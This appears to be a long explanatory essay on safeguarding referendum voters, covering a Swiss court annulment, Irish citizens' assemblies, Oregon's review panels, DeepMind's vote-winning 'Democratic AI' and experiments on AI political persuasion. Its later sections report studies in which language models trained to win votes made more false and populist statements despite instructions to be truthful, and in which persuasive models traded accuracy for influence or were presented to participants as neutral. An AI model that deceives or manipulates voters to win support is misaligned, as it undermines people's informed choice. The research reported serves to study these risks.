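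The standard of proof matters because nobody can rerun a referendum with the right number. To change the result, about 27,500 people, less than 1% of those who voted for or against, would have had to switch from no to yes. A number more than five times too low could plausibly have led that many people to vote no, but this is far from certain, because the initiative would also have defined marriage as a union between a man and a woman, and some people opposed it for that reason. A court that demanded proof that the error changed the result would have had to uphold the vote.

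The annulment did not lead to another vote. The initiative's backers withdrew it in 2020 and pursued the matter by other means.

### What a court can correct

The court could act because the error was a number that officials could check against tax records, and because the margin was small. It reviewed the general state of public information before the vote, since Swiss law does not allow a direct challenge to the government's explanations in the voters' booklet. The result would probably have stood despite the same false number if the initiative had lost by 20 points, so a proposer who expects a comfortable win has less to fear from review.

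In an earlier Swiss case, voters narrowly approved a reform of company taxation in February 2008 after the government had greatly underestimated the lost revenue. In 2011 the Federal Supreme Court criticised the government's information but let the result stand, partly because companies had already relied on the new law. In the marriage case, voters had said no and the law had stayed the same, so the court could annul the result without undoing anything. If residents relied on a false forecast when they approved a plan, a court might hesitate to cancel it once the operators had refitted the valves. A waiting period before the work began would give critics time to check the figures.

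Courts are less useful against selective emphasis. If the government had given the right number of couples but put it on the last page, after a long account of the lost revenue, a complainant would have had a much weaker case. Judges also can't easily review private messages unless someone has kept copies.

Someone also has to find the error. Swiss voters could not have counted the couples themselves, and two years passed before the government published the correction. The tax administration held the records and had published the false estimate. The water system would likewise hold the reservoir data and write the forecasts, so outside engineers would need that data before the vote to check the forecasts.

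## Citizens' assemblies that advise voters in Ireland and Oregon

The Swiss court corrected the vote on married couples' taxes three years after people voted. Ireland and Oregon leave the decision to voters but have tried to help them beforehand, by having a small group of citizens study the question and report to everyone else. Irish assemblies meet before an amendment is written and recommend what it should do, while Oregon's panels meet once the text is final and explain it.

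### From an assembly to a referendum in Ireland

Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum, and since 2012 governments have repeatedly convened an assembly first. The one on gender equality led to two votes in March 2024, by these steps:

1. Parliament set the question. On the government's proposal, it asked for recommendations on gender equality in general, including the constitution's words about women in the home.
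2. A research company recruited 99 members at random to reflect the population, and the government appointed a chairperson.
3. The chairperson and staff, with a group of expert advisers, chose the speakers and briefing papers. Anyone could send in a submission.
4. Members agreed 45 recommendations, which reached parliament on 2 June 2021, according to *"No" in referendums on gender equality*.
5. A committee of both houses studied them and called for a referendum in December 2022.
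6. The government wrote two amendments and published them in December 2023. Both houses had passed them by 24 January 2024.
7. The electorate voted on 8 March 2024. A simple majority of votes was enough to pass each amendment.

The assembly's members finished their work 33 months before the vote. They had no say over the final wording or the date, and only parliament could put an amendment on the ballot.

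Random selection also depends on the people who carry it out. In early 2018 the staff of an earlier assembly discovered that a recruiter had found seven replacement members through personal contacts. The seven had joined after the assembly voted on abortion, so they could not have affected those votes.

### Three approvals in six votes

Between 2015 and 2024, Irish voters approved three of the six amendments that grew out of assemblies. The turnout figures in the table come from the *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024) by An Coimisiún Toghcháin, Ireland's independent electoral commission.

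| Vote | What the assembly recommended | What the ballot proposed | Yes | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Allow same-sex marriage | The same | 62.1% | 61% |
| May 2015 | Lower the minimum age for presidential candidates | Lower it from 35 to 21 | 26.9% | 61% |
| May 2018 | Replace the constitutional ban on abortion with a power for parliament to legislate | The same | 66.4% | 64% |
| October 2018 | Replace the offence of blasphemy with a general provision that includes incitement to religious hatred | Remove the offence without replacing it | 64.9% | 44% |
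| March 2024 | Protect family life beyond marriage | Recognise families founded on "other durable relationships" | 32.3% | 44% |
| March 2024 | Oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care | Have the state "strive" to support care within families | 26.1% | 44% |

Politicians made up a third of the Irish body that considered same-sex marriage. Of all its members, 79% backed same-sex marriage, but polls had already found that most of the public did too. The referendum result is therefore weak evidence that the body changed voters' minds. The body may have done more to persuade politicians that they could safely call a referendum.

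In the assembly, 64% voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason, close to the 66.4% who later voted yes in the referendum. But referendum voters were deciding only whether parliament should have the power to legislate on abortion. The government published an outline of its planned law before the vote, allowing abortion on request up to 12 weeks, whereas voters in 2024 had no such outline.

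### Why voters rejected both amendments in 2024

The family amendment left "durable relationships" for the courts to define. The commission had to explain the phrase to the public but could not say which relationships it would cover. An Coimisiún Toghcháin reports that voters were uncertain about the amendment's practical effect because the government had proposed no legal definition and had not explained how tax, welfare, inheritance and immigration law might change. According to JURIST's *Ireland voters reject constitutional amendments aimed at changing the definition of family* (2024), the parliamentary committee had suggested a more expansive definition.

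The care amendment would have removed a clause about mothers' "duties in the home". The assembly wanted to replace this with a duty on the state to support care in the home and the wider community, as the legal scholar Seána Glennon explains in *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland*. The government's text covered only care by family members, which the state would "strive" to support. Glennon thought it looked like a weaker provision designed to avoid an enforceable obligation. The commission thought "strive" required some positive action, but pointed out that the constitution also uses the word in an article that nobody can enforce in court.

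A week before the vote most forecasts still pointed to two approvals, according to Democracy International, a group that campaigns for direct democracy. For Ipsos B&A's *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2025), interviewers questioned 3,557 people as they left polling stations. Those who had voted no gave these as their main reasons:

| Reason | Family | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Vague or confusing wording | 27% | 12% |
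| Lack of information (for care, also lack of clarity) | 16% | 25% |
| No need for change, or disagreement with it | 17% | 16% |
| Distrust of the government, or a protest | 7% | 6% |
| Reduced responsibility for the state | – | 8% |

The commission's own report gives higher figures for the family vote, with 38% of no voters objecting to the undefined phrase and 32% finding the wording confusing. Wording ranks first in both sets of figures. The survey also underrepresented no voters on the family amendment, at 57% against 68% in the actual count, probably because they were more likely to refuse an interview. Some people who disliked the change itself may also have found it easier to tell a stranger that the wording was unclear.

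The Jersey Evening Post reported that Mary Lou McDonald, the leader of the opposition party Sinn Féin, blamed the government for disregarding the assembly. Carers and disabled people also complained, and Global Women's Strike's *Irish referendum results not a return to the Ireland of the past* describes the care amendment as the state refusing responsibility towards them. The group asked supporters to vote yes on the family amendment and no on the care amendment.

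In the survey, about 12% of those interviewed said they had split their vote this way. The share was about 20% among voters under 35 and 31% among people who favoured the left-leaning Social Democrats. Weak wording on care could therefore explain much of the six-point gap between the two results. It cannot explain why the family amendment fell almost 18 points short of a majority, because 54% of those interviewed had rejected both amendments.

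Others preferred the existing constitution. On the eve of the vote, the Catholic Herald's *Ireland's 8 March Referendums* (2024) suggested that the government might regret not leaving the family alone. Glennon adds that the amendments did not address an obvious problem. The constitution had been an obstacle to same-sex marriage and legal abortion, but it did not clearly prevent the government from helping carers or unmarried families.

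The short timetable made all this worse. The commission had 13 weeks from publication to polling day, including Christmas, and some households received its booklet only three days before the vote. It has since asked for at least 16 weeks. The political scientist Jane Suiter says the assembly had met online during the pandemic, so the press and public paid it little attention. Only 47% of the voters interviewed knew it had taken place, so the rest could hardly have been following its advice or punishing the government for ignoring it.

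The evidence suggests that unclear wording was the largest single cause of the defeat, though a substantial group wanted no change at all. It does not show that the assembly's own text would have passed. The courts would have had to decide much of what "reasonable measures" meant, and people worried about the cost might have voted against a duty that carers could enforce.

Voters who wanted a stronger duty faced a choice like the one over Oregon's school budgets, in which they could accept a plan they thought too weak or keep the fallback. They lost little by rejecting the plan, because the old clause had few practical effects and Sinn Féin had promised to hold the votes again on the assembly's terms if it won office. But Sinn Féin stayed in opposition after the November 2024 election, so the old clause remained.

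### How Oregon's panels work

In Oregon, anyone who collects enough signatures can put a proposed law on the ballot. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of voters explains one such measure to the other voters. The legislature authorised a trial for the 2010 election and created a permanent commission in 2011.

Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission* describes the procedure. The commission picks a measure, considering its cost and whether it would amend the constitution. It then assembles and pays a panel of 18 to 24 voters who reflect the state by where they live, party, voting history and age. The panel meets for at least 24 hours over three to five consecutive days, with two trained moderators. Supporters and opponents of the measure get equal time unless a majority of the panel decides otherwise.

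The members write up their key findings and the arguments on each side, in statements of up to 250 words. A statement on the measure's cost needs the support of three quarters of the members. Witnesses from both campaigns can comment on the draft arguments for and against. The state then prints the statements in the official pamphlet that goes to every registered voter.

The panel's page gives readers reasons from people who had no stake in the campaign. It also includes any claim the panel considered important, even if the campaigns would rather have left it out. This addresses part of the problem with ballot titles, since few voters will look up a measure themselves but many leaf through a pamphlet that arrives by post.

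### Whether the statements inform voters

John Gastil and Katherine Knobloch, who study public deliberation, have followed the reviews since they began. Their 2023 paper with Ársælsson and other colleagues, *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge*, pooled survey experiments on 13 reviews held between 2010 and 2018. In these experiments, 10,872 registered voters judged 82 factual claims about the measures, with each voter judging about six on average. Those who read the panel's guide knew more about the policy. The effect was stronger among people who had more faith in deliberation.

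People often accept facts that suit their side and reject the rest, which psychologists call directional motivated reasoning. Gastil and colleagues found little evidence that participants read the statements this way, and some evidence that the statements made readers want to be accurate. These findings matter if a proposer's messages play on voters' loyalties, but a person who answers factual questions correctly may still not vote for what she wants.

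The effect on votes is harder to establish. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* concerns Measure 73, which set longer minimum sentences for certain repeat offenders. In an online experiment, reading the panel's statement changed how Oregon voters weighed competing values, what they knew and how they intended to vote. A telephone survey also linked use of the statement to voting choices, though some results were mixed. A survey of this kind cannot rule out that people who read official statements already differed from those who did not.

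The panel opposed Measure 73 by 21 votes to three. The electorate passed it with 57%.

One reason is that a statement affects only those who read it. According to the Democracy Fund, a foundation, Gastil found that nearly half of Oregon's voters were aware of the statements in autumn 2012. Fewer will have read them, although about two thirds of the readers in the researchers' surveys found them helpful. The awareness figure is probably too high, because people who agree to answer questions about an election probably follow politics more closely than those who don't, and few people agreed. *The Citizens' Initiative Review*, a presentation of the research to legislators, gives response rates of 9% for the 2010 telephone survey and 4% for the 2012 one.

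As with the title of Proposition 8, the statewide effect depends on the share of voters reached. If 30% of voters read a statement and it lowered their support by 20 points, statewide support would fall by six points, which could decide a close contest but would rarely stop a popular measure.

### A review without money or measures

The review's rules were still in force at the start of 2026 under the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 250 — Initiative and Referendum*, although the legislature had considered a bill in 2023 to abolish the commission. In practice the programme has struggled to operate.

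The Oregon Legislative Policy and Research Office's *Direct Democracy in Oregon* (2020) reports that no statewide review took place in 2018 or 2020 because the commission lacked money. The commission relies on foundations and individual donors, and the legislature has never funded it. It may not take money from companies, unions or political committees, which stops a campaign from paying for a friendly panel but also rules out the most obvious sources of income.

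Fewer initiatives also reach the ballot. Oregonians voted on 18 citizens' initiatives in 2000 but on only two in each of 2022 and 2024, according to OPB's *Citizen-driven ballot measures could become more rare* (2025). In 2026 sponsors filed 88 proposals and none qualified, so even a well-funded commission would have nothing to review. Nesbitt (2026), in *Are we letting Oregon's initiative process become a playground for political weirdness?*, notes that the November ballot will have no initiative for the first time since 1966.

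### Lafont's objection to deferring to an assembly

Ballange (2024) imagines a country about to vote on its pension system. Two weeks before polling day, a group of randomly selected citizens announces that raising the retirement age is more reasonable than taxing excess profits. A voter who has not studied the issue must decide whether to follow the group's advice.

Lafont (2017), a philosopher at Northwestern University, argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* that voters have no good reason to follow an assembly's recommendation blindly. She starts from the idea that citizens govern themselves only if they can endorse the laws they live under. Defenders of assemblies say that voters can trust the members because the members are ordinary people like themselves. Lafont grants that the members have no hidden interests, but denies that they share each voter's values. A representative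 group from a divided society will be divided too. The minority heard the same evidence as the majority and reached the opposite conclusion, so voters cannot tell which side they would have joined.

In the Irish assembly, for example, 64% of the members backed abortion without restriction as to reason. If the assembly mirrored the public perfectly, a voter who knew only that result could conclude that she had a 64% chance of agreeing with those members after the same discussions. A devout Catholic would have reason to put her own chance much lower. She could read the members' reasons to find out whether she agreed, but then, as Lafont says, she would be trusting her own judgment rather than the assembly's.

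Lafont's second step is that deliberation makes the members less like the public. They resemble it when they arrive, but studying the question changes their opinions, as it is meant to. By the end they speak for a hypothetical public that has thought about the matter. If 24 Oregonians had been able to veto Measure 73, they would have overruled a majority that had never heard most of what they had heard.

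Her critics agree that deliberation changes opinions but see this as the advantage of assemblies. A government that follows ordinary polls may be responding to people's impressions of headlines. Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, replies that voters have many reasonable options between working everything out themselves and following advice blindly. They can use their own judgement to decide when to defer, how far and to whom. A voter might give an assembly's view more weight on a technical question than on a moral one, or after a vote of 21 to 3 than after one of 13 to 11.

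Voters also take advice from parties and campaign groups. Lafont thinks this is easier to justify than following an assembly, because a voter can choose an organisation that shares her values. A voter cannot trust both Oxfam and a chamber of commerce when they disagree about poverty, and an assembly contains people from both sides. This is a good reason to follow Oxfam on questions of value, but a weaker one on questions of fact, where an organisation may leave out evidence that hurts its cause.

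Lafont mainly criticizes assemblies that make decisions themselves. She supports using assemblies to challenge public opinion. A minority can point to a representative group that came to share its view after hearing the evidence, which gives the majority reason to reconsider. Oregon's statements largely work this way, since they give arguments as well as a verdict and leave voters free to disagree. Ireland's assemblies do so less well when most of the public never hears their reasons, as in 2024.

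Lafont discusses an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit that, like Measure 73, concerns sentencing. Pettit fears that politicians will exploit public anger after a terrible crime to demand harsher sentences, so he would have a commission that includes ordinary citizens oversee sentencing. Lafont answers that a country is safe from such manipulation only once its citizens have settled the question in their own minds, as most Europeans have on the death penalty. If a commission bypasses them, she argues, the next campaign can still sway their opinions. Her remedy is more durable, but it can take years, so it offers little protection in a vote held next month. Oregon's voters received the panel's arguments by mail and still passed the measure.

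### What an assembly adds against a skilled proposer

An assembly gives voters analysis that does not depend on the proposer. If the water system in the imagined city put its graduated rule to a vote, a panel could ask the system's engineers how the rule would affect a family of seven, hear from the hill districts and a rival hydrologist, and notice that nobody had defined "heavy user". It could then report its findings to every household. This works best against vague wording and selective facts, provided that members can get independent evidence and are protected from outside pressure while they meet.

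Nobody in Ireland had this job by 2024. The assembly had disbanded, and the commission could explain the amendments but not argue for or against them. In an Ipsos B&A survey, 62% of the voters asked about the commission's booklet said they had read it. If the booklet had included a page by the assembly's former members comparing their recommendations with the government's text, that page might have reached more people than knew the assembly existed.

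The proposer keeps other kinds of control. Irish members answer the question parliament gives them, and the government may then rewrite their answer, put it to a vote at a bad time or shelve it. An Oregon panel cannot amend a measure or add an alternative, and the attorney general writes the ballot title. In 2017 the Oregon Legislature considered a bill to give that task to committees of citizens, but the attorney general still had it in 2020. The title must describe the result of a no vote in up to 25 words, which helps voters who would otherwise misjudge the fallback. Neither kind of assembly can stop a proposer from making the fallback worse.

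Some of these gaps would be easy to close. A city could let the members who made a recommendation meet again to judge the final text, and require their verdict to appear on the ballot paper. It could also let them put their own version to the vote alongside the proposer's. Residents would then choose among the two versions and the fallback, so the city would need a voting rule that kept the proposer from gaining an advantage through the order of the questions. It would also have to pay for the panel from a fund that the utility could not cut, since a proposer in Oregon can escape review when the commission runs out of donations.

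## Democratic AI, a system trained to win votes

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, let people try two rules for sharing money before voting on them, whereas voters in Ireland and Oregon had to judge proposals from descriptions. An AI system had designed one of the rules. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers trained that system solely to design a rule that most people would vote for.

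### The investment game

Four people play online for real money. In each round one player receives 10 coins, and the other three each receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins, depending on the group. Every player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The computer multiplies the fund by 1.6, and a "referee" shares it out according to a rule.

If the referee shares the fund equally, a player gets back 0.4 coins for each coin she puts in, and the other three get 1.2 between them. The group gains when everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping her coins. Contributions fell over the ten rounds when Koster and colleagues tested equal sharing.

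The researchers compared equal sharing with two other rules from political philosophy. Suppose the richer player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the three others each contribute all 4 of theirs. The 17 coins in the fund become 27.2.

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | By the number of coins each player contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
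| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of her own coins each player contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player in this example gets back less than she put in, and she would do best to contribute nothing. In the experiment, richer players contributed less under this rule when the others were poorer, which left less for everybody. To win votes, a rule has to appeal to the poorer majority without discouraging the richest player from contributing.

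### Training against simulated voters

Trying out millions of rules on people would have cost too much, so the researchers built simulated voters:

1. They recorded how roughly 4,000 people played pilot versions of the game under various rules.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate those people by predicting how many coins a player would contribute next, and added a formula for how she would vote.
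3. They used reinforcement learning, in which software improves a score by trial and error, to find the rule that won the most simulated votes against a rival.
4. They tested the rule on new people, added the new games to their data and repeated the process.

The pilot games showed that votes depended most on how much a player received in relation to her starting coins. The formula gives her chance of voting for rule A over rule B as

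1 / (1 + *e*^(−1.4*d*))

where *d* is the extra amount A pays her over the game, divided by the coins she receives each round. Suppose A pays a player four coins more than B. If she receives 2 coins a round, *d* is 2 and the chance that she votes for A is 94%. If she receives 10, *d* is 0.4 and the chance is 64%. The same four coins therefore win more support from a poorer player, and the poorer players have three of the four votes.

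To find a strong rival to train the system against, the researchers ran a tournament among rules that mixed the three principles, and the liberal egalitarian rule won. Koster and colleagues' preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), reports no voting cycles, so the order of the contests could not have changed the winner. The system then played about ten million simulated games against the winning rule.

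### How people voted

New players began with ten rounds of equal sharing and then played ten rounds under each of two referees, in an order that varied between groups. Nobody explained the referees' rules or told players which one came from an AI system, but charts showed what everyone had contributed and received. Players then voted for one of the referees, and a lottery weighted by the votes chose the referee for four more paid rounds. A referee with three of the four votes had a 75% chance of being chosen, so players could not gain by voting against their real preference.

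| Rival | Votes for the AI system's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated players who maximise their own earnings | 57.2% |
| Trained human designers | 62.4% (63.3% in the preprint) |

The winning rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. This gave both rich and poor players a reason to contribute at least that much.

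The rule trained on self-interested simulated players paid mostly the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up worse off, including the majority the rule favoured. But when all four players had the same number of coins, the two AI-designed rules did about equally well.

The human designers were 61 former players, who earned £2 for each vote they won. They had practised on three full simulated games and one short one. Koster and colleagues consider them a strong comparison because people have a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair sharing. But the result does not show that the system would beat economists who had months to work on a rule.

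The preprint also compares the simulated votes with the real ones. The figures below are for contests against the liberal egalitarian rule.

| Coins each poorer player received | Simulated votes for the AI system's rule | Real votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% |

The published paper combines the two most unequal settings, where the AI system's rule won 47.4% of the votes and had no reliable advantage. In the most unequal setting alone, the simulation predicted a narrow win for the AI system's rule, but most people voted for the other rule. The simulated voters helped find a popular rule but predicted its margin poorly. A city that replaced a ballot with a simulated vote could therefore adopt a rule that most residents would have rejected.

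### What voters learn from a trial

A player's belief that a referee would make her better off was the strongest predictor of her vote. She had played ten rounds under each referee, so she had direct evidence of how much she earned under each, and no description could have hidden a low payout from her. The winning rule stayed the same after the vote.

A trial protects voters only against effects that appear before it ends, so it could miss slow damage to the reservoir. A system that adapted its behavior could also treat residents well until the vote and then change. The city would need to freeze the rule during the trial and require a new vote before any change.

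It would also need to try the alternative under similar conditions. If residents lived under the graduated cut in a wet summer and the equal cut in a dry one, they might credit the graduated cut for benefits that came from the rain. Two similar groups of districts could start with different rules and swap halfway through, on dates that the operators did not choose. Even so, the system would collect data on residents throughout the trial and could use it to design the next proposal.

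Some actions, such as building a desalination plant, can't be tried out first. Players in the experiment also risked little. They earned up to £8 in total, and a bad choice affected four rounds of a game. Residents who chose badly might spend a summer without enough water, and the city might not be able to reverse the damage.

### When votes become a constraint

Koster and colleagues' system was trained only to win votes. A company might instead give its system another goal and require it to win a majority. Suppose the water system can propose any of four rules, and its operators want to save money.

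| Rule | Forecast yes vote | Operators' saving |
|---|---|---|
| P | 66% | $1 million |
| Q | 58% | $3 million |
| R | 52% | $6 million |
| S | 45% | $9 million |

A system that maximises votes proposes P. A system that maximises savings subject to winning a majority proposes R, much as an Oregon school board could ask for the largest budget that would pass. If the second system's forecasts may be wrong by five points, it needs a forecast of at least 55% to be sure of a majority, so it proposes Q. If its engineers reduce the error to one point, it can propose R again. Better forecasts therefore help residents when the system maximises votes, but can hurt them when it only needs a majority to pursue another goal.

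The AI system's rule finished 16.2 percentage points above half the vote against strict egalitarian sharing, and 4.5 points above half against liberal egalitarian sharing. A proposer with a goal other than winning votes could give up some of this margin to pursue that goal and still win, and it would have over three times as much to give up against the weaker rival.

In the preprint, Koster and colleagues say that people keep some control by choosing the rivals. *HCMD-zero* (2022) trains a rule without such rivals. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep mechanism design* that the method starts with a random rule and asks people to vote between two trials of it, whose results differ by chance. The researchers train a new rule on those votes and repeat the process. After about seven cycles, the method produced a rule more popular than strong human-designed ones. This avoids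 relying on researchers' ideas of a good rule, but it also removes the control that comes from choosing the rivals.

The game had other protections that a city might lack. The referee had to pay out the whole fund, so it could not keep a share. It also had no memory of earlier rounds and treated the four players' positions alike, so it could not keep a record of one player and use it to make her a special offer. A water system with named accounts could do this unless the city prevented it.

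A system trained for a well-meant goal can still depart from what people prefer. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system trained to maximise players' total earnings instead of votes. Four players drew on a shared pool of 200 units and could return some of what they received, and the amount they returned grew by 40%. The system temporarily cut off players who returned nothing, and it shared more equally when the pool was full. In the first experiment, players earned about 150% more under this system than under the best simple rule.

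The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitated this policy. In a later comparison, a retrained version of the system produced higher earnings, but players clearly preferred the simpler rule. They found it fairer and easier to understand, and would rather play under it again. They may have preferred it because it produced more equal earnings, because the researchers had explained the simple rules to them, or both.

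*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies a similar problem in networks where people exchange resources locally. The goal is sustained cooperation rather than votes, so a city using such a system would still have to find out whether residents wanted its rule.

### Winning votes with words

Training a system only to win votes is not enough to protect voters if the system can also write campaign messages. In Koster and colleagues' game, the system could win votes only through what it paid people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write statements for election candidates, based on the candidates' real biographies. Simulated voters chose one statement from each pair, and the models trained on the statements they chose.

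The trained versions won 52.4% to 54.9% of the votes against the originals, depending on the model and the training method. The share of statements containing disinformation rose from 5.7% to about 7% in one model and from 5.1% to 6.4% in the other, although El and Zou had instructed the models to remain truthful. Populist rhetoric also increased.

The increases are small in absolute terms, and no human voters took part in the election test. El and Zou tested one model's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained version 56.2% of the time, but buying a product differs from choosing a candidate. The experiment is better evidence that training for votes can encourage false statements than that those statements would win a real election.

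A city could reduce this risk by keeping the design of a rule separate from the campaign for it. The system would submit the rule and its forecasts, and somebody else would write the explanation. Outside engineers would still have to check the forecasts.

### Minorities and the limits of counting votes

Koster and colleagues warn that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense. They think the danger is less acute in their game because the poor outnumber the rich, as they do in real economies. But the richer player had only one of the four votes. Her main protection was that she could stop contributing coins the others needed, which is why the rule that neglected her failed.

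Many minorities have no such power. Residents who need extra water for dialysis at home have few votes and nothing to withhold. A system that maximised votes could ignore them, and so could a proposer who bought the cheapest majority with credits on water bills. Koster and colleagues suggest adding protections for minorities to the system's objective. The vote count cannot determine which groups to protect or how much support to give up for them, so somebody would have to decide both.

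In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022), Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh object to calling the method democratic. They argue that democracy also involves leadership, organised groups and deliberation, during which people may change their preferences. The experiment had no stage for discussion. Its voting formula was also based on payouts, so it could not predict the effect of an argument that persuaded a richer player to accept less. Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom worked on the experiment, accept much of this criticism and call training on votes "only a limited version of democracy".

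Oliver Hauser, one of the researchers, said in a University of Exeter announcement (2022) that the method keeps humans "in the loop". People supplied the data and the votes, but the players could not propose a rule or reject both referees. The researchers deny that their results support government by AI, and want elected representatives to decide whether to adopt any rule the method produces. They do not know whether players would have voted differently if they had known which referee was the AI system, or if somebody had explained the rules to them.

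Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people could change their behaviour during training to sway the final rule, and that the method is not guaranteed to withstand this. Residents who know how the system works might reject a plan they liked to get a better offer, as Oregon's voters could when they expected a smaller budget request to follow. Large water users could organise this more easily than thousands of households, so the system could learn a distorted picture of what residents want.

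## AI persuasion in conversation, from a ballot measure to expert debaters

El and Zou tested their models' campaign statements on simulated voters. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI models argue with real people in the four experiments reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Three were about candidates for national office, and the fourth, which comes closest to the vote in the imagined city, was about a ballot measure.

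### Arguing for and against a ballot measure

In 2024 Massachusetts voted on Question 4, a proposal to legalise and regulate certain psychedelic substances. Lin and colleagues asked 501 people how they would vote, on a scale from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes), and why. They gave each person's reasons to an AI model and instructed it to persuade that person to vote yes or no, in everyday language and ideally in fewer than 200 words at a time.

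People with strong opinions talked either with a model that argued against their position or, as a control, with one that argued that cats are better than dogs. Everyone else talked with a model that took one side of the measure.

| Support beforehand | Participants | Comparison | Difference in support afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 99 | Model arguing for yes, against the control | 14.8 points higher |
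| 20 to 80 | 193 | Model arguing for yes, against model arguing for no | 22.7 points higher |
| Above 80 | 209 | Model arguing for no, against the control | 5.6 points lower |

The middle group matters most in a close vote. A small shift can change the vote of a resident who starts at 45, while an opponent who moves from 5 to 20 still votes no. But this group had no control conversation, so the 22.7 points are the gap between the results of two opposite campaigns, and how much each contributed is unknown. The figure for strong opponents is imprecise, with a 95% range of about 6 to 24 points. The sample also had twice as many strong supporters as strong opponents, although the state's voters went on to reject the measure.

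The conversations also affected opinions on other questions. Support for legalising drugs in general differed by 4 to 9 points in the direction the model had argued, though views on cannabis did not change detectably. A proposer that persuades people on one question may therefore have an easier time with its next proposal.

Most of the models' claims were accurate. An AI fact-checker gave them a median score of 90 out of 100 and found no significant difference in accuracy between the two sides. Two largely accurate cases left similar people more than 20 points apart, and a check for false statements alone would have found little wrong with either case.

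### Smaller changes on election candidates

In the candidate experiments, participants rated their preference between two politicians on a scale from 0 to 100. After the conversations, people who had talked with models supporting opposite candidates differed by 2.9 points in the United States (Kamala Harris or Donald Trump), 10.0 in Canada (Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre) and 9.9 in Poland (Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki).

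All three gaps are much smaller than the 22.7 points on psychedelics, but that figure leaves out people with strong opinions, and the candidate figures include them. Familiarity probably explains some of the remaining difference, since most Americans had known for years what they thought of Trump, while few had studied the licensing of psychedelics. If so, votes on an AI system's proposals would resemble the ballot measure more than the presidential election, because hardly anyone has a settled opinion on a formula for cutting water.

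The American models also tried to influence turnout, encouraging their own candidate's supporters to vote and giving the other side's supporters reasons to stay at home. Supporters' stated likelihood of voting rose by about 2.5 points, and opponents' did not fall detectably. This may be somewhat reassuring for a city with a turnout quorum, but at least half of the participants had said at the start that they would definitely vote, and less committed people might be easier to discourage.

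Lin and colleagues report that they told participants in the American experiment that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and revealed its instructions only afterwards. This seems to contradict Nature Asia (2025), which states that participants in these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The researchers had ethical safeguards and a scientific reason for this approach. A proposer that presented its own advocate as neutral would be deceiving voters, which is manipulation even if every fact in the conversation is true.

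### What makes a model persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured what increases this kind of influence. Nineteen models argued with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model.

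| Change to the model or its instructions | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 pp |
| Different later training of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model (August 2024 and March 2025 versions) | 3.5 pp |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive draft reply, in open models | 2.3 pp |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 pp |

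For comparison, the models moved opinion by 8.3 pp with only the simple instruction. To build the reply-picker in the third row, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reply-picker chose one. This made a small open model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A proposer could therefore get around the restrictions that companies place on their largest models by training a small one itself. It would need records of conversations and their results, which a utility with a chat service and regular surveys could collect.

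Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling, and found that instructing the AI to use facts and evidence worked best. Appeals to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening, did worse than a simple instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion.

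When Lin and colleagues forbade some models to use facts, the gap between the two sides fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. People who changed their minds were apparently responding to the information the models gave them. That is more encouraging than if they had responded to flattery, but it also means the quality of the information matters a great deal.

### More claims, and more false ones

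Hackenburg and colleagues used another AI model to fact-check the claims in their experiments, and validated its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Accuracy was lower where persuasion was higher. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate overall than the less persuasive August 2024 version.

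Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive choices:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 pp | 15.9 pp |
| Change among people who disagreed at first | 15.2 pp | 26.1 pp |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

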